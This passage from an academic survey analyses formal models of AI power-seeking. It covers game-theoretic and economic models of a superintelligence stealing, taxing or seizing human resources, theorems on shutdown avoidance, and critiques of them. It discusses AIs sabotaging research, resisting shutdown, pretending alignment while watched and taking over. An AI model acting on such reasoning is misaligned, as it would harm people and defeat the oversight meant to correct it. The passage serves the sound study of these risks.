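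Salib then argues that AIs will acquire three abilities in order: seeing the danger in a stronger AI, building one, and aligning it with their own goals. Each seems to require the one before it and more. Nearly everyone can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, a small number of people can improve on the best systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted in 2024 that progress would stall for a while once AIs reached roughly human ability, at least if the AIs had any say. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, but largely on instruction, so this is weak evidence of what they would choose to do.

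Salib expects people to stop running old models when they have better ones. This weakens his argument, because an AI that declines to improve itself may soon be switched off. If the AI in the earlier example had only a 10 percent chance of staying in use, its 0.01 would be worth 0.001, and it would build a successor if the chance of loyalty were above about 0.13 percent. Salib suggests that AIs in this position might instead sabotage human research by corrupting data or planting bugs. He also thinks an AI could hack, deceive people or control weapons without ever improving itself.

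### Flight, tribute and credit

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) starts from a harder case, in which the AI can control any helpers it builds. He assumes that a superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc for paperclips, and that humans own the zinc. He then asks whether it would steal the zinc, and repeats the question with progressively weaker humans.

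At first the humans can punish theft, for example by fining the AI or cutting off its electricity. If they are better off punishing theft than tolerating it, the threat is credible and the AI buys the zinc. If they are worse off punishing it, the AI steals the zinc.

Thompson next makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals, to whom people can flee. It can take everything now, which drives people away, or it can skim a smaller amount in every period, which doesn't. Let S be what it gets from taking everything, L what it gets in each later period after people have left, and T what it gets in each period by skimming. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a unit one period from now is worth to it today. Skimming is better if

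T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δL/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ(S − L) ≥ S − T.

With S at 10, T at 6 and L at 2, for example, the AI skims if δ is at least 0.5. At a δ of 0.9, it values skimming at 60 and stealing at 28. This incentive protects people only if they can leave and take their productive capacity with them, and they can't take a mine or a farm. Thompson also assumes that the rival steals less, perhaps because it is more benevolent or needs less zinc.

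Thompson then removes the option to leave, which makes the remaining AI a monopolist. He borrows an idea about human rulers from the economists Mancur Olson and Martin McGuire. A ruler who can count on taking a share of everything a country produces has what Olson called an encompassing interest in its prosperity. Subjects who expect to lose everything stop producing, so the ruler does better by taxing them at a moderate rate. The inequality stays the same, with T now standing for tax. Thompson thinks an AI would be patient because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expects its owners or a rival to shut it down next year has good reason to be impatient, however long it could run.

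In the most pessimistic case, the AI has only one chance to steal. People then have a reason to produce only what they need to live on, since the AI would steal any surplus. It can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, so it has to pay for zinc in advance. This argument comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on producers and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The AI pays if the discounted value of the zinc is at least as high as the value of ignoring people and doing something else. People deliver because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

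Credit gives people some bargaining power only if the AI prefers leaving them alone to robbing them while they are poor. Thompson considers this realistic because poor people have so little to steal. But they do have land, and an AI that wanted it would gain by robbing them. An AI that can wait for people to deliver goods could also force them to work and wait for the results. Thompson discusses slavery only for an AI with an encompassing interest, which he says would give its slaves food, education and medical care if that raised their output.

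### Whether human output is worth keeping

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't escape, and that the AI is impatient. A simple tribute calculation shows that a fourth condition is also necessary.

Suppose people produce 1 − t units in each period when the AI takes a share t of what they make. The AI collects t(1 − t), which peaks at 0.25 when t = 0.5. People then produce half as much as they would if it took nothing and keep half of that, so they live on 0.25 instead of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the first payment today, the tribute is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5 to the AI. If the land people live on and the matter they use are worth more to it than 2.5, it does better to seize them.

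The economic models and the region model disagree here. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an agent to trade with people only as long as trade yields more than force, and Thompson accepts that comparison. His model avoids their prediction by assuming that human output is worth keeping (T > L in the notation above). If the AI could replace people with machines and get more from the same land, L would be larger than T, and stealing would be better than taxing in every period, however patient the AI was.

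In fact, patience can make the AI prefer seizing land to taxing the people on it. Suppose that people pay a tribute of 0.25 per period on land where machines would yield 0.3, and that clearing the land and building the machines costs 1 unit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the tribute is worth 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 and seizure is worth 0.3/0.1 − 1 = 2, so the AI keeps taxing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the tribute is worth 25 and seizure 29, so the AI clears the land. Patience raises the value of future tribute, but it also raises the value of future returns from other uses of the land.

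Thompson defends the premise in a footnote about comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better than people at making zinc, its processing power may be so valuable for other work, such as interstellar engineering, that the AI does better to let people make the zinc. This answers the objection that the AI would be better at everything, but not the objection that people use up resources. If someone consumes 5 units of energy to make zinc that the AI could make with 3, including the value of the processing power diverted from other work, the AI gains by taking the energy and making the zinc itself.

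The premise is plausible while AIs depend on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories, but much less plausible once machines can do that work. Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing people own but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests people could pay it to stop, but payment works only if people have something the AI wants, and this AI is self-sufficient.

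### Legal rights and the gains from trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), a law review article, Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein model humans and AIs as opponents in a game. They start from the fact that the law treats AI systems as their makers' property. If an AI's goals overlap with its company's by 40 percent, the company has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The AI can't achieve its goal once it has been replaced, so it has reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein add that both sides will need resources to achieve their goals and will have to compete for them.

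They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The following illustrative payoffs, which are not from the article, have this structure:

| One side's choice | The other stays peaceful | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AIs with punishment would not help much, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has little more to lose. They also reject giving AIs only a right not to be shut down, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and whatever AIs gained from it, people would lose. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might then trade a cancer cure for computing power to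 use for its own goals. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides better off. Over many years, the gains from trade would add up to far more than either side could get by destroying the other.

If trade under contracts adds 3 to each side's payoff when both are peaceful, peace is worth 6 to each side, and attacking a peaceful opponent is still worth 4. Attacking is no longer always better, but it is still the better response to an opponent who is about to attack, since 1 is better than 0. With these numbers, a side should stay peaceful only if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the other will too.

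The proposal also relies on people having something to sell. If trade added only 0.5 to the AI's payoff, peace would be worth 3.5 to it and attacking would again be better whatever people did. Salib and Goldstein, like Thompson, appeal to comparative advantage, and think people could have something to sell for longer than many expect. Trade also makes the AI richer, which may make it more likely to win a fight. Salib and Goldstein discuss the worry that AIs would use their contracts to gain power and conclude that the benefits are larger. Their case is strongest for the first AIs of roughly human ability, which could gain a lot from trade and could easily lose a war.

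### Machines that multiply without wanting to

People could also lose their resources to machines that have no goals. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which nobody steals and no machine plans ahead. Machines use electricity to make either more hardware or goods for people to consume. People own all the electricity and all the firms, and they decide how much electricity each machine gets. Each machine's software determines a fixed number h of new machines for it to make, each with a copy of that software. The machine uses its remaining capacity to make consumption goods.

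As an illustration, suppose that a world has one unit of electricity and that H machines produce 4H/(1 + H) units of output. Consumption is highest with one machine, which makes 2 units of output, one to replace itself and one for people. Its software therefore has an h of 1. If a copying error produces a few machines with an h of 1.01, they make slightly more copies of themselves and slightly fewer goods. If buyers can't tell them from the others, their number grows by 1 percent in each generation and is about 21,000 times larger after a thousand generations. In the long run there are three machines, which together make three new machines and nothing for people.

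Ely and Szentes prove that prices prevent this if buyers can see exactly which software a machine runs. Machines that make too many copies of themselves can then have a price of zero, so firms give them too little electricity to spread. If buyers see only a noisy signal of what a machine produces, however accurate, the only stable equilibrium is the one with no consumption. This is because smaller increases in h are harder to detect, so as the increase shrinks, the market penalty shrinks much faster than the machine's advantage in reproduction.

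People still own all the electricity in this equilibrium, but its price has fallen to zero, so selling it earns them nothing. Ownership fails to protect them partly because, in the model, the supply of electricity is fixed and its owners sell it at any price. Real owners could refuse to sell, or could use the electricity themselves. An easy defense against copying errors is to compare each copy with the original, bit by bit. This would reveal every altered machine without anyone having to understand the software. The comparison wouldn't help if machines designed or trained their successors from scratch, because there would be no original to compare them with.

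## Theorems about most possible reward functions

Most of the models so far describe what an agent with a particular goal, such as getting zinc or turning 0s into 1s, would do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought that their result held for most agents but had no way of counting them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019; published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021), provides a way to count. It fixes the environment, lets the goal vary, and proves that in certain environments, most goals favor choices that keep more options open.

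### A robot in a hallway

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. At each step the agent is in one of a set of states and chooses among the actions available there. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects at each step it spends in that state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, as Thompson's AI did with δ. An optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

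This small example isn't from the paper. A robot in a hallway can go left into a closet, where it would shut down for good, or right to a landing, from which it can enter a kitchen or a library. The kitchen and library doors lock behind it. Let a, m, b and c be the rewards of the closet, landing, kitchen and library, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

If the robot goes left, it earns a at every later step. If it goes right, it earns m once and then the larger of b and c forever. Going right is better if

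(1 − γ)m + γ max(b, c) > a.

When γ is close to 1, the landing's reward hardly matters, and the robot heads for the room with the highest reward. Each of the three rooms is equally likely to have it, so going right is optimal for about two thirds of reward functions. When γ is 0, the robot only compares m with a, and going right is optimal for half of reward functions. In general the share is 1/2 + γ/6, which is 65 percent when γ is 0.9.

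### Power as average achievable value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, following one prominent view in philosophy. Let V*(s, γ) be the highest total that an agent starting in state s can expect for a given reward function R. They average this over a distribution of reward functions, with two adjustments:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

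Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so the result stays bounded as γ approaches 1.

In the example, the closet has a POWER of 1/2 because a robot stuck there can get only that room's reward, which averages 1/2. The landing has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws. The hallway has a POWER of about 3/4 when γ is close to 1, since the robot can still reach all three rooms.

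Going right therefore lowers the robot's POWER from 3/4 to 2/3. Turner and colleagues still count it as power-seeking because, by their definition, one action seeks more power than another if it leads to states with higher POWER. The robot loses less control by going right than by going left, but it doesn't acquire anything.

### What "most" means

The two-thirds result relies on drawing the rewards at random. A designer who wants the robot to switch itself off at night will give the closet a high reward, and the robot will then go left. Turner and colleagues therefore define "most" in a way that doesn't depend on how people choose reward functions. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states.

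There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to the closet, kitchen and library. The table shows the best choice in each case for a robot with γ close to 1.

| Closet | Kitchen | Library | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

The proof is a swapping argument. Whenever the closet has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the kitchen's makes the kitchen best. Repeating the swap restores the original arrangement, so different starting arrangements give different results. The arrangements that favor going left therefore can't outnumber those that favor going right.

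Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favor one action over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements make the first action strictly better as make the second strictly better. A bare majority or even a tie is therefore enough. The same reasoning covers probability distributions over reward functions, so it applies to most rearrangements of any belief about the agent's goal, but not necessarily all.

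The swap works only if what the agent can do after one choice contains a copy of what it can do after the other, once the states are relabeled. Turner and colleagues prove one version for every discount factor, but it requires a copy of the whole path, which they acknowledge is a hard condition to satisfy. The robot's environment does not meet this condition because the stop on the landing has no counterpart on the left. Their other main theorem covers agents that maximize average reward, the limiting case where γ is 1. It requires a copy only of the states or cycles in which the agent can settle, and the robot's environment meets this condition.

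This difference matters. Suppose the closet, landing, kitchen and library have the rewards 0, −1, −100 and −10,000 in some order, and γ is 0.9. The closet is best in 14 of the 24 arrangements, because a single step on a very bad landing can outweigh the benefit of reaching a better room. The landing stops affecting the choice only when γ is above 0.9999, and the closet is then best in just 8 arrangements. A condition of "little discounting" can therefore require γ to be extremely close to 1.

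A corollary covers shutdown. Agents that maximize average reward tend not to end up in any one resting state if they could reach others. This applies to the kitchen as well as the closet, since four of the six arrangements in the table send the robot somewhere other than the kitchen. But an agent can't leave shutdown, so one that ends up elsewhere must never have entered it. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. If going left means dying to a ghost, most reward functions make another direction better, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

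### From options to resources

Resources do not appear in any of the theorems. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. The conjecture is natural because an agent with more resources can usually reach more states.

In a simple example, an agent can either take over a power station and then settle in any of six states, or leave the station alone and settle in either of two others. It can't reverse this choice. If the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, taking the station is optimal for three quarters of the ways to assign any eight different rewards to the eight states.

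This conclusion depends heavily on how the example is built. If the agent could come back for the station later, leaving it alone now would not remove any options, and the theorem would no longer apply. Each of the six states also needs its own reward. If the states differ only in how much electricity the agent has left, an agent that doesn't care about leftover electricity has no reason to prefer any of them. Unlike in the region model, the resources here are part of the state, so the count includes goals that reward hoarding them.

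The calculation leaves out the station's owners. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents. Keeping options open can even protect other people's property. They suggest that, by the same theorems, a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase right away, since breaking it would reduce what the robot can do later.

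The route to a state with more power is also not always the best choice. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first route is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions because it is a detour for the rest. Collecting resources can be a detour too. A driver with enough fuel to get home could reach more places by stopping for more fuel, but would get home later.

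### Agents that are not optimal

Learned policies are rarely optimal, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. It applies to any decision rule that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns a choice. The rule is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if rearranging the parameter can always change a choice of A into a choice of B. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same parameter twice, at least n times as many parameters lead to B as to A. This strengthens the original result, which established only a majority or a tie. In the hallway example, there are two such rearrangements, so the ratio is at least two to one.

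Their example is again Pac-Man, who can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. An agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility is retargetable from death to fruit. An agent that picks one of the three at random, whatever its parameter, survives two thirds of the time. Another rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1, so it survives for five of the six numbers. A rule that always chooses death isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

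The rule with the six numbers has no goals and does no planning, yet it counts as tending to seek power. The theorem depends on how many parameter settings lead to an outcome and doesn't require the agent to want anything. This makes it very general but also weakens what its title suggests.

Capability still matters, because a weak learning algorithm may not be retargetable. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the algorithm DQN doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can send it elsewhere. A better explorer such as Go-Explore can find keys and swords in other rooms, and changing the reward changes where it goes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since a useful training method has to work for many tasks. In 2022, they thought reinforcement learning agents weren't dangerous because they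 couldn't learn the complicated behavior needed to resist their designers.

The result also depends on whether the decision rule is retargetable over moves or over outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and dies unless it climbs down the ladder. Under most parameters, a rule that is retargetable over first moves will choose one of the other four, and the player will die. A rule that is retargetable over later outcomes will usually choose to climb down, because staying alive makes more outcomes reachable. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over moves less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

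Real designers usually reward a few measurable features instead of giving each state its own number. An agent might earn points for each unit of timber and stone it holds at the end. If both weights are positive, it collects both materials, and if the weights are −1 and −2, it gets rid of both. Swapping the two weights doesn't change what it does in either case. Most rearrangements of a reward function over individual states would be too irregular for anyone to write down, so a result that holds for most of them may tell us little about the goals people actually choose.

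### Goals that training leaves open

Neither theorem deals with the goals that a trained agent learns, which Krakovna and Kramar (2023) take up in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They start with CoinRun, a game in which researchers trained an agent on levels with a coin at the far end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" had earned the same rewards in training, so those rewards couldn't separate the two goals.

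Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training is optimal. They assume the agent learns a goal drawn at random from this set. They then place it in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where no state it can reach, including the shutdown state, appeared in training.

Training never touched these states, so swapping their rewards gives another training-compatible goal. If shutting down is optimal for some goal, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can return to repeatedly gives a goal for which avoiding shutdown is optimal. This is because, in the model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other reward again and again. With n such states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that favor one choice or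 the other, which is about 91 percent for ten states.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are never negative, and that the discount factor γ is high. They hope that later work will relax these assumptions. Excluding negative rewards matters because an agent that loses a point at every step might score higher by shutting down.

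The condition on training matters even more. The swap is consistent with training only because the agent never encountered shutdown or any of the alternatives while it was learning. If the agent had been shut down during training, training would have constrained how it values shutdown, and the theorem wouldn't apply. The result is best read as a warning about situations that training doesn't cover. It is an open question whether an advanced system would ever be in a situation with nothing in common with its training. CoinRun agents, for example, learned something about coins and level ends that influenced what they did later.

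### Turner's later view

Turner came to doubt that we can learn much about trained systems from these theorems. The 2022 paper already included a footnote cautioning that it used "reward function" loosely, as if the function described the trained agent's goals. In an essay that year, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that rewarding a system for picking up trash strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, but doesn't necessarily make it want rewards or give it a table of how good each outcome is.

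The 2021 theorem counts reward functions by what their optimal policies would do. If reward is a training signal and not a goal, that count doesn't establish how many trained networks would avoid shutdown. In 2023 Turner wrote that he still considered the narrow technical claims correct but thought them practically irrelevant to alignment, because real policies aren't optimal and reward functions aren't goals. He also said he had been wrong to dismiss a critic who warned him about thinking in terms of optimal policies.

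In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a memo for a 2024 retreat, Alex Turner rejected prominent counting arguments for deceptive alignment. These arguments hold that training is likely to produce an AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims, because so many possible goals would give it a reason to pretend. They have the same weakness as the theorem about reward functions, because the number of goals that would lead to a behavior doesn't determine how likely training is to produce one of them.

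Turner still thinks the theorems offer some insight into agents that plan with an internal utility function. For such an agent, the swaps rearrange what it actually wants, but someone would have to show that training is about as likely to produce one arrangement as another.

### Staying switched on and taking over

Thorstad accepts the mathematics of the 2021 paper but disputes what follows from it. In an objection he calls premise shifting, he argues that the case for catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. He reads Turner and colleagues as supporting a different claim, that an agent with such dangerous goals would resist being shut down, which matters only if such agents exist. He adds that power in their sense is the ability to get what one wants, so an agent might seek it to benefit humanity, drink green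 tea or save the whales.

The theorem also covers harmless goals. A robot that prefers the library does not want to harm anyone, but it has a reason to stay out of the closet. If people want to switch it off to correct a mistake, it also has a reason to stop them. To be sure of stopping them, it might need to control the switch, the electricity supply and perhaps the people themselves. A harmless goal would then lead the robot to acquire resources to avoid being shut down.

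The reply gives agents a motive but doesn't show how strong it is. The theorem counts how many reward functions favor each choice, not by how much, so a robot that barely prefers the library counts the same as one that strongly prefers to avoid the closet. In the hallway example with random rewards and γ close to 1, two thirds of reward functions favor avoiding the closet when doing so doesn't reduce later rewards. If evading shutdown lowered every later reward by 0.2, the share would fall to 47 percent. How far an agent would go to evade shutdown therefore depends on the resistance it meets, as it did for Gans's AI, which had to spend resources to gain strength.

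Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad is right that the step from keeping options open to taking over the world needs a separate argument, which the 2021 paper doesn't provide.

### Dreamland

Thorstad also argues that if the theorem did identify a danger, designers could easily remove it. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent can do elsewhere, and the same theorem then implies that most reward functions favor going there.

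Putting eight numbered cots in the robot's closet, with a separate reward for lying on each, turns the closet into a small Dreamland. The robot now has ten places to end up, and eight are in the closet. When γ is close to 1, 80 percent of randomly drawn reward functions favor the closet, up from a third without the cots.

Anyone who accepts this conclusion must accept that designers could make agents harmless by adding cots. The alternative is that a sophisticated agent would see that the cots are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he points out that it means giving up the argument from counting states. If eight cots should count as one, we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is one state and the outside world is many.

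The same problem can arise without any new furniture, because the share of reward functions that favor the closet depends on how the modeler describes the world. Suppose the robot presses one of two buttons at each of two steps, and the state includes a record of every button it has pressed. The first press sends the robot left or right, and in the closet the second press only lengthens the record. Going left and going right each lead to two possible records, so if the robot's reward depends only on the final record, half of all reward functions favor the closet.

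A defender of the theorem can reply that we should count only the differences a goal might plausibly depend on. The kitchen and the library differ in food and books, while the cots differ only in their numbers. People will train agents to build bridges, write software or make money, none of which happens in Dreamland. An agent that wants a bridge will therefore stay out, however many sheep are available, so Dreamland does little for safety.

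This is a good reply, but it makes the conclusion depend on a premise about what agents will want, and that premise doesn't follow from the symmetry of the environment. Tarsney observes that results relying on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals or its environment give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals and situations.

### Whether an agent could easily have had other values

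Thorstad's remaining objection is that rearranged values are "motivationally inert," because an agent acts on the values it has. If it gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state 2 or less, it shuts down, even though most rearrangements of those numbers would make it avoid shutdown. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

He illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have had those values. Helping her is best in one of the two arrangements of these values. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, it is best in only 6 of the 24 arrangements of all four. Nobody would conclude that he is now half as likely to help her, since thinking of more crimes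 doesn't change his character. In his 2024 working paper, Thorstad makes a related complaint, that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers. People want to know what is likely to happen given the choices designers will make, not what would happen if the designers exercised no judgment.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but claim only that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. Turner has also argued that harmful goals needn't be much more complicated than harmless ones. If a short program computes a reward function that favors shutdown, adding a few lines that swap the rewards of two states produces another fairly short program that favors avoiding shutdown. So a designer can't count on simplicity alone to rule out harmful goals, though a neural network's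 training may not favor short programs in this sense.

Krakovna and Kramar offer a stronger reply, because they rearrange only the values that training left undetermined. Thorstad's upbringing taught him not to rob people, so those two values could not realistically have been swapped in his case. An agent in a situation unlike anything in its training has had no such lessons, so its values there could more easily have been different. But this holds only to the extent that training really left those values undetermined. Thorstad was presumably never taught what to do if he met an old lady on the Moon, and he would still not rob her. People apply what they have learned to new cases, and trained systems do too to some extent, so it is a strong assumption that an agent's goal is drawn at random from all the goals compatible with its training.

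Training could make agents safer than counting reward functions suggests. Thorstad argues that an AI with imperfect moral learning and imperfect training data could still reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. He points out that language models already show considerable moral understanding. When he told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to give everyone tumors to speed up the research. The refusal is evidence that the model interpreted the instruction sensibly, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do if it could carry out such a plan.

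Training could also make agents more dangerous than one would expect from counting reward functions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an advanced system with misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behavior. Its good behavior would earn high rewards, so training would reinforce the misaligned goals that produced it. Turner has more recently argued that many tasks people want done involve gaining power, so training on them may teach a system to value power for its own sake. Rewarding an agent for making money, for example, strengthens whatever led it to pursue money, even if most other reward functions would have favored leaving the money alone.

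## Decision trees with randomly drawn goals

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume particular rules for how an agent gets resources, and Turner and colleagues assume an agent that collects discounted rewards step by step. Tarsney's framework needs neither assumption. His agent still maximizes expected utility, but it can value final outcomes in any way and face any situation with a finite number of steps.

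### Positions and lotteries

Suppose a foundation wants to influence whether a town builds a bridge, a school or a park. Tarsney represents situations like this as decision trees. At some points in the tree the agent chooses which branch to follow, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one outcome from a finite set of at least three.

A strategy specifies what the foundation would do at each point where it has a choice, and it may choose at random. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, and these probabilities together form a lottery. The foundation compares branches only by the lotteries it could reach on each, and it follows the branch that contains the lottery with the highest expected utility.

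To represent ignorance about the agent's goal, Tarsney draws its utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- Symmetric: swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function, so the bridge is as likely as the school to have any given utility.
- Regular: every range of utility functions has some chance of coming up, so no goal is excluded in advance.
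- Almost surely non-uniform: the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

Utilities don't have to be evenly spread, and they may be correlated across outcomes. A random agent maximizes a randomly drawn utility function and breaks ties between options at random.

Tarsney then considers ways of ranking positions in a tree and asks how well each ranking predicts a random agent's choice between two branches. A ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

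### Regions of a triangle

With three outcomes, every lottery is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents getting one project for certain, and the center represents an equal chance of each. A position in the tree corresponds to a region of the triangle, and Tarsney's basic idea is that a larger region means more power.

His simplest relation is inclusion, under which one position has more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Suppose that in one position the foundation can only let the town toss a coin between the bridge and the school, while in the other it can also secure the park. If it values the park above the average of the bridge and the school, it prefers the second position. Otherwise it is indifferent and chooses at random. When the three utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of all foundations prefer the second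 position and half of the rest choose it by chance, for a total of 75 percent. Inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

Interiority is a stronger relation, in which one position has more power than a second if all the second's lotteries lie strictly inside the first's region. Suppose that with a small budget, the foundation can give any project it picks a 50 percent chance, leaving 25 percent for each of the other two. With a large budget, it can raise the chance of its chosen project to 80 percent, leaving 10 percent for each of the others. By mixing strategies, it can reach every point of a small triangle with the small budget, and every point of a larger triangle around it with the large budget.

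Tarsney proves that interiority is absolutely convergent. The argument has four steps:

1. Take the best lottery that the agent can reach from the weaker position.
2. This lottery lies strictly inside the stronger position's region, so the stronger position also offers every lottery close to it.
3. The agent does not value all outcomes equally, so it likes some outcome more than another. Moving a little probability from the worse outcome to the better one improves the lottery.
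4. If the change is small enough, the improved lottery is still available from the stronger position, so the agent prefers that position.

In the example, the large budget raises the foundation's expected utility by 0.45 times the difference between its highest utility and its average utility. The gain is positive unless the foundation likes all three projects equally.

An agent that strictly prefers a position will also run some risk to reach it. Suppose the foundation has to gamble to get the large budget, and if it loses, the town gets the project the foundation likes least. By the numbers above, every foundation would accept any chance of losing below one in six. A foundation that cares only about its favorite project would accept any chance below 37.5 percent.

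### Resources as a way to enlarge the region

Money, energy and computing power fit the interiority relation if they raise an agent's chance of success whatever its goal. The foundation example is set up so that the budget does this. Tarsney thinks his result somewhat supports the claim that resource acquisition is a convergent instrumental goal, but he calls the connection tenuous. Assuming that a resource helps with every possible end is, in his words, "quite a bit of idealization."

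The relation fails in several ordinary cases. If the larger budget helps only with the bridge and the school, it does nothing for a foundation that wants a park. If the foundation has to sell the park land to raise the money, it loses some lotteries while gaining others. If it can already secure the bridge with certainty, its region includes a corner of the triangle, and a corner can't lie strictly inside any other region. A foundation that wants the bridge then gains nothing from a larger budget.

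Tarsney finds that survival and information fit the two relations somewhat better. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could probably have had the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing. An agent that acquires free information can still reach every lottery it could reach before, because it can ignore what it has learned. But most real choices rule out some possibilities, so Tarsney expects that options will rarely if ever satisfy either relation exactly. He defends the results as useful approximations, like theorems about free information, which are useful even though information is almost never free.

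He also tries looser relations that, like those of Turner and colleagues, allow the outcomes to be relabeled before the comparison. A position where the foundation can secure either the school or the park then counts as more powerful than one where it can secure only the bridge.

| Relation | The stronger position's region | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Contains the other region and more | Strict |
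| Interiority | Contains the other region strictly inside it | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Contains a relabeled copy of the other region and more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Contains a relabeled copy strictly inside it | Strict |

Permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent because the extra lotteries may not change any agent's choice of branch. In Tarsney's counterexample, one branch gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to three outcomes, which we can take to be the bridge, the school and the park. The other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Agents that prefer the bridge to the school take the first branch and the rest take the second, so the split is even. The second branch's additional option helps only agents that would have gone there anyway.

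### Removing one outcome or boosting another

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. A numerical measure of power would rank every pair, but Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no complete ranking is even weakly convergent.

The proof uses two positions. In one, the agent can remove any single outcome and face equal chances of the rest, so with three outcomes, the remaining two each have a probability of 1/2. In the other, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which with three outcomes gives probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The better position depends on how many outcomes the agent likes.

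| Agent | Utilities | Remove one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An easy-to-please agent prefers removal because it mainly needs to avoid the one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent prefers the boost because it needs a better chance of the one good outcome. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has 0, the agent prefers removal when the middle outcome's utility is above 1/3. Two thirds of agents therefore prefer removal if utilities are independent and evenly spread. But Tarsney's conditions also allow a distribution in which nearly all agents are hard to please and so prefer the boost. If we don't know the agent's goal, we also don't know which distribution is right.

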